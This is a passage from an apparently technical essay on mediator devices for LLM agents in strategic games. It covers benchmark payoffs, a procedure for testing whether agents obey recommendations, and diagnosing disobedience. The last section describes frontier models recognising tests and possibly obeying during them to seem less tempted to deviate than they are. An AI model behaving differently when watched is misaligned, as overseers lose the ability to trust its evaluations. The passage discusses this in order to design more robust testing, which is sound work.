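| Average over all models | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Scores are a model's own payoffs, so a model can score above 1 by profiting from others or below 0 by being exploited. Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o often failed to delegate even to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as best but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-performing models gradually replaced the others, average scores under both mechanisms rose to about 1.

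Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single match-up. The prompts also included every payoff and an instruction to the models to maximise their own points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents whose objectives the mediator has to estimate.

A mediator can also learn when to intervene. Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, using only the players' total welfare as feedback (*Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, ICML 2026). In classic two-player games, it did better than never intervening or always intervening, and about as well as middling hand-written mediators. It learned to leave the models alone in games where they already coordinated, but it worked poorly with prompts unlike those it had trained on. It works without an estimate of the agents' payoffs, so it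 cannot show an operator whether the agents gain by following its advice.

### A procedure for testing obedience

A coordinator can test a device directly before using it:

1. Give the agent the rules, the odds of the device and its own recommendation, and record its action. Start every replay with an empty memory.
2. Change the names and order of the actions at random. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) did this in its tests with lettered options, so that a model's preference for certain letters cancelled out. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also swapped which option favoured which player.
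3. Write the instructions in many different ways.
4. Include replays without any recommendation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) points out that agents can do better than a Nash equilibrium without a shared signal, for instance by converging on an obvious choice, so good results are not always due to the device.
5. Replay each recommendation a few hundred times and calculate the deviation rate with a confidence interval.
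6. Compare the results with the rate that the CC-CE predicts.

The effect of wording is hard to guess. In Galat and Rizoiu's experiment, sales were as high with a bare "Yes" or "No" as with a full sentence, and persuasive language did not raise them. But Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. The coordinator should also check which messages the agents received. Galat and Rizoiu discovered that for 54 minutes their system had sent the standard wording to buyers who should have received the persuasive one.

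If an agent deviates in 10 of 200 replays, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. If it never deviates in 300 replays, the coordinator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Both calculations assume independent replays, but a model often gives the same answer to the same wording. With 20 wordings, ten replays of each and a correlation of 0.5 between replays of the same wording, 200 replays give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around 5% then runs from about 1% to 17%, so adding wordings usually improves the estimate more than adding replays of the same wordings.

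The comparison in the last step requires a sample of agents, because the CC-CE makes a prediction about a population. In Chicken with κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, lasting errors would lead about one agent in six to push nearly every time it is told to yield, while the rest would almost never do so. Testing one agent repeatedly cannot confirm this figure, and neither can testing fifty copies of the same model with the same objective, which would amount to a single observation. In a sample of 50 agents with independent errors, the coordinator should expect about eight to usually push when told to yield, though any number from 3 to 13 would be unsurprising.

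### Finding the cause of disobedience

An agent may disobey because its payoffs were misestimated, its choices are noisy, or it distrusts the other agents. Better estimates help with misestimated payoffs, and a larger margin or a more reliable model helps with noisy choices. Distrust can be addressed with evidence that the others obey, or a promise to compensate the agent if they do not.

Following Cason and Sharma's example, the coordinator can replace the other agent with a program that always obeys, and tell the agent being tested about this. It can also replace the tested agent's real objective with payoffs stated in the prompt, which removes the estimation error. Using neither change, each one alone, or both gives four tests.

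| | The other player is an obedient program | The other player is a free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs stated in the prompt | Noisy choice | Noisy choice and distrust |
| The agent's real objective | Noisy choice and misestimated payoffs | All three |

If the agent deviates much more often in the right column than in the left, it distrusts the other player. If it deviates more often in the bottom row than in the top, the coordinator has probably misjudged its payoffs. The coordinator should otherwise keep the description of the other player the same, since models react to hints about who they are playing with. To measure distrust more finely, the coordinator could vary how many of the other players disobey without revealing the number. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a similar design in a game where agents have to rely on each other but aren't told how many of the others are corrupted.

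Changing the odds of the device can also separate noise from misestimated payoffs. Suppose an agent told to yield pushes in 50% of replays when the coordinator estimates that it would lose 0.5 by pushing, and in 27% when the estimate is 1. These are the estimated losses under the best devices for margins of 0.5 and 1. The log-odds of pushing are 0 and about −1, so a change of 0.5 in the deviation gain shifts them by 1, and β is 2. Log-odds of zero mean that the agent is indifferent when the coordinator estimates a loss of 0.5, so the coordinator has underestimated the deviation gain by 0.5. If its estimates had been right, an agent with the same β would have pushed in 27% and 12% of replays. This calculation assumes logit choice and the same estimation error under both devices. Testing a third device would show whether the log-odds lie on a straight line.

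Testing every agent in every game would be expensive. Za and colleagues, who analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, found that 5 to 10 calibration scenarios were enough to explain about half the variation in a model's later choices. Such a short test would help a coordinator decide which agents to test thoroughly, but it leaves too much variation unexplained to justify a stated confidence of 95%.

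### From the test to real use

The frontier models of late 2026 often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in real use. An agent could also obey during tests to seem less tempted to push than it is.

Tests are more convincing if they look like ordinary work, for example if the coordinator mixes them with real jobs. Records from real use are even more convincing. The device draws its recommendations at random, so normal operation is also an experiment in which the coordinator can compare what an agent does after "yield" with what it does after "push". The coordinator can also keep checking its payoff estimates by switching at random between two devices that both satisfy the required margin.
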